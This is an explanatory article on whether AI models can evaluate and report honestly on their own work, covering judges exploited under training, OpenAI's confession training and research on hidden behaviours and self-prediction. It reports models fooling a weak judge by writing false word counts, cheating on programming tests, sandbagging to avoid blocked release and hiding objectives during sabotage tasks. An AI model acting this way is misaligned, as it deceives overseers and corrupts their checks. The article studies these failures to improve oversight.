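A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to what happened when a model was trained against it. Liu and colleagues measured judges' agreement with the gold standard on a scale where 100 is perfect. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason but had a rubric for each request scored 89.7, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3. Yet training against the first lowered the gold-standard scores, while training against the second raised them.

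Judges that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning were also easier to exploit than those that wrote about 200, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 gave the best results. Reasoning in words therefore made the smaller judges harder to exploit in ways the gold standard could detect, but it didn't prevent answers that wrongly earned high scores from both the judge and the gold standard.

This is good evidence that strong selection can find the mistakes of an evaluator that reasons. It is weaker evidence about self-evaluation, because the judges were separate from the models they scored. The search also used up to 1,200 steps of training rather than a planner looking for weaknesses. An agent that compares three plans selects far less strongly than that training did.

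### Rewarding confessions separately

Self-evaluation can also help people oversee a model even when it doesn't guide the model's actions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to write a second output, called a confession, about its answer.

After the model answers, a system message asks it for a report. In the report, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, including unstated ones, and assesses whether the answer followed each one. It also mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and earn another by admitting it. This removes the incentive to describe the work too favourably, as did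 the condition in which Africa and Ting kept a model's grade out of its reward.

The judge that scores confessions can make mistakes too, so the model could try to fool it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that confessing honestly should usually be easier than fooling the judge. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while cheating has a 50% chance. The reward for the answer then favours cheating.

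Now suppose that a false confession would also fool its judge half the time. A model that cheated can often show how it did so, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole answer for hidden ones. If the judge accepts an honest confession 90% of the time, the average reward is 0.9 for an honest confession and 0.5 for a false one.

OpenAI tested this idea with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge missed more of these failures. The same weak judge also graded the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

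In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model had nothing to confess. If it had misbehaved in 22% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess one violation in five.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well.

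The results varied between tests. Confessions seemed to get worse in a test of sandbagging, where a model gives wrong answers on purpose because it has read that a high score would prevent its release. Most of these cases were borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain why.

Confession training improved the model's reports but may not have made it more honest. The untrained model already confessed fairly well, and a check of the confessions it missed found no deliberate omissions, so training may only have taught it to be more thorough. The word-count experiment is better evidence of honesty, because the model had learned to mislead its judge in that experiment. But OpenAI didn't repeat it without confession training, so it isn't clear how much the training contributed.

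Other methods have made models more honest when they would otherwise lie. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. The models became more likely to reveal hidden objectives in sabotage tasks, even under pressure to conceal them.

In another set of experiments, training models to answer honestly about their own behaviour raised their average honesty from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar tests. Three of these tests used models that researchers had trained to lie. Training the models to use an output section reserved for honest statements brought no further gain, so it isn't yet clear that confessions work because they have a separate channel.

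### What a confession can leave out

A model can only confess to faults it has noticed. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't recognised. A model with blind spots like those in the medical image tests could therefore honestly report that it did nothing wrong.

The fixed format is another limit, because a model may answer every question honestly without mentioning a problem that nobody asked about. Its written reasoning might reveal such a problem. Barak and colleagues gave confessions to a monitor, a second model that looks for particular features of the first model's behaviour. In many of the tests, the monitor did worse with confessions than with the written reasoning, though in some cases confessions helped. The tests weren't ideally suited to confessions, since many were about what had influenced an answer, not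 whether the model had done something wrong. Confessions also work when a model writes no reasoning, which would be useful if future models reason less in readable text.

Readers of the post by Barak and colleagues raised a more serious objection. An agent trained to confess could learn to report what it knows, or it could learn to report what a reviewer would conclude. Both habits produce the same confession when a reviewer can see the fault, so training rewards both. If the agent tampers with a measurement in a way that no human reviewer would spot, the two habits give different reports. "No problems found" is then as hard to check as the original work, and the judge may mark the true report as wrong.

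Another reader replied that training mostly strengthens tendencies a model already has, so a few mistaken rewards shouldn't displace honest reporting if it is already the stronger tendency. The counterargument was that models cope well with random errors in their rewards but learn from consistent ones, and these errors would all favour reporting what a reviewer would say. To test who is right, researchers need faults that they know about but the judge can't detect.

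Researchers can create known faults by training a hidden behaviour into a model, although this doesn't fully reproduce the problem. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) built a small add-on that makes a model describe what it learned from such training. It detected all seven behaviours they tested and gave about half as many false reports as the best earlier method.

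Asking a model about itself is less dependable. Two studies looked at emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly much more widely. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models described themselves as more harmful after such training and less harmful after researchers retrained them to behave well. The effect was clear in models trained on harmful trivia answers and weaker in those trained on harmful code. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of themselves can differ from their behaviour, depending on the subject of the harmful training.

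Models are worse still at predicting what they will do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as give in to pressure or misuse a tool, and compared the predictions with the models' behaviour in nine evaluations. The correlation was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but was 0.28 when they answered the same question about capable AI agents in general. The models' answers therefore showed no sign of special knowledge about themselves.

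Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions on narrow topics, but it also changed the behaviour being predicted. A confession avoids this problem because it is about an answer the model has already written and can reread. A developer who wants to know whether a model cheats will probably learn more by asking it about work it has just finished than by asking what it would do.
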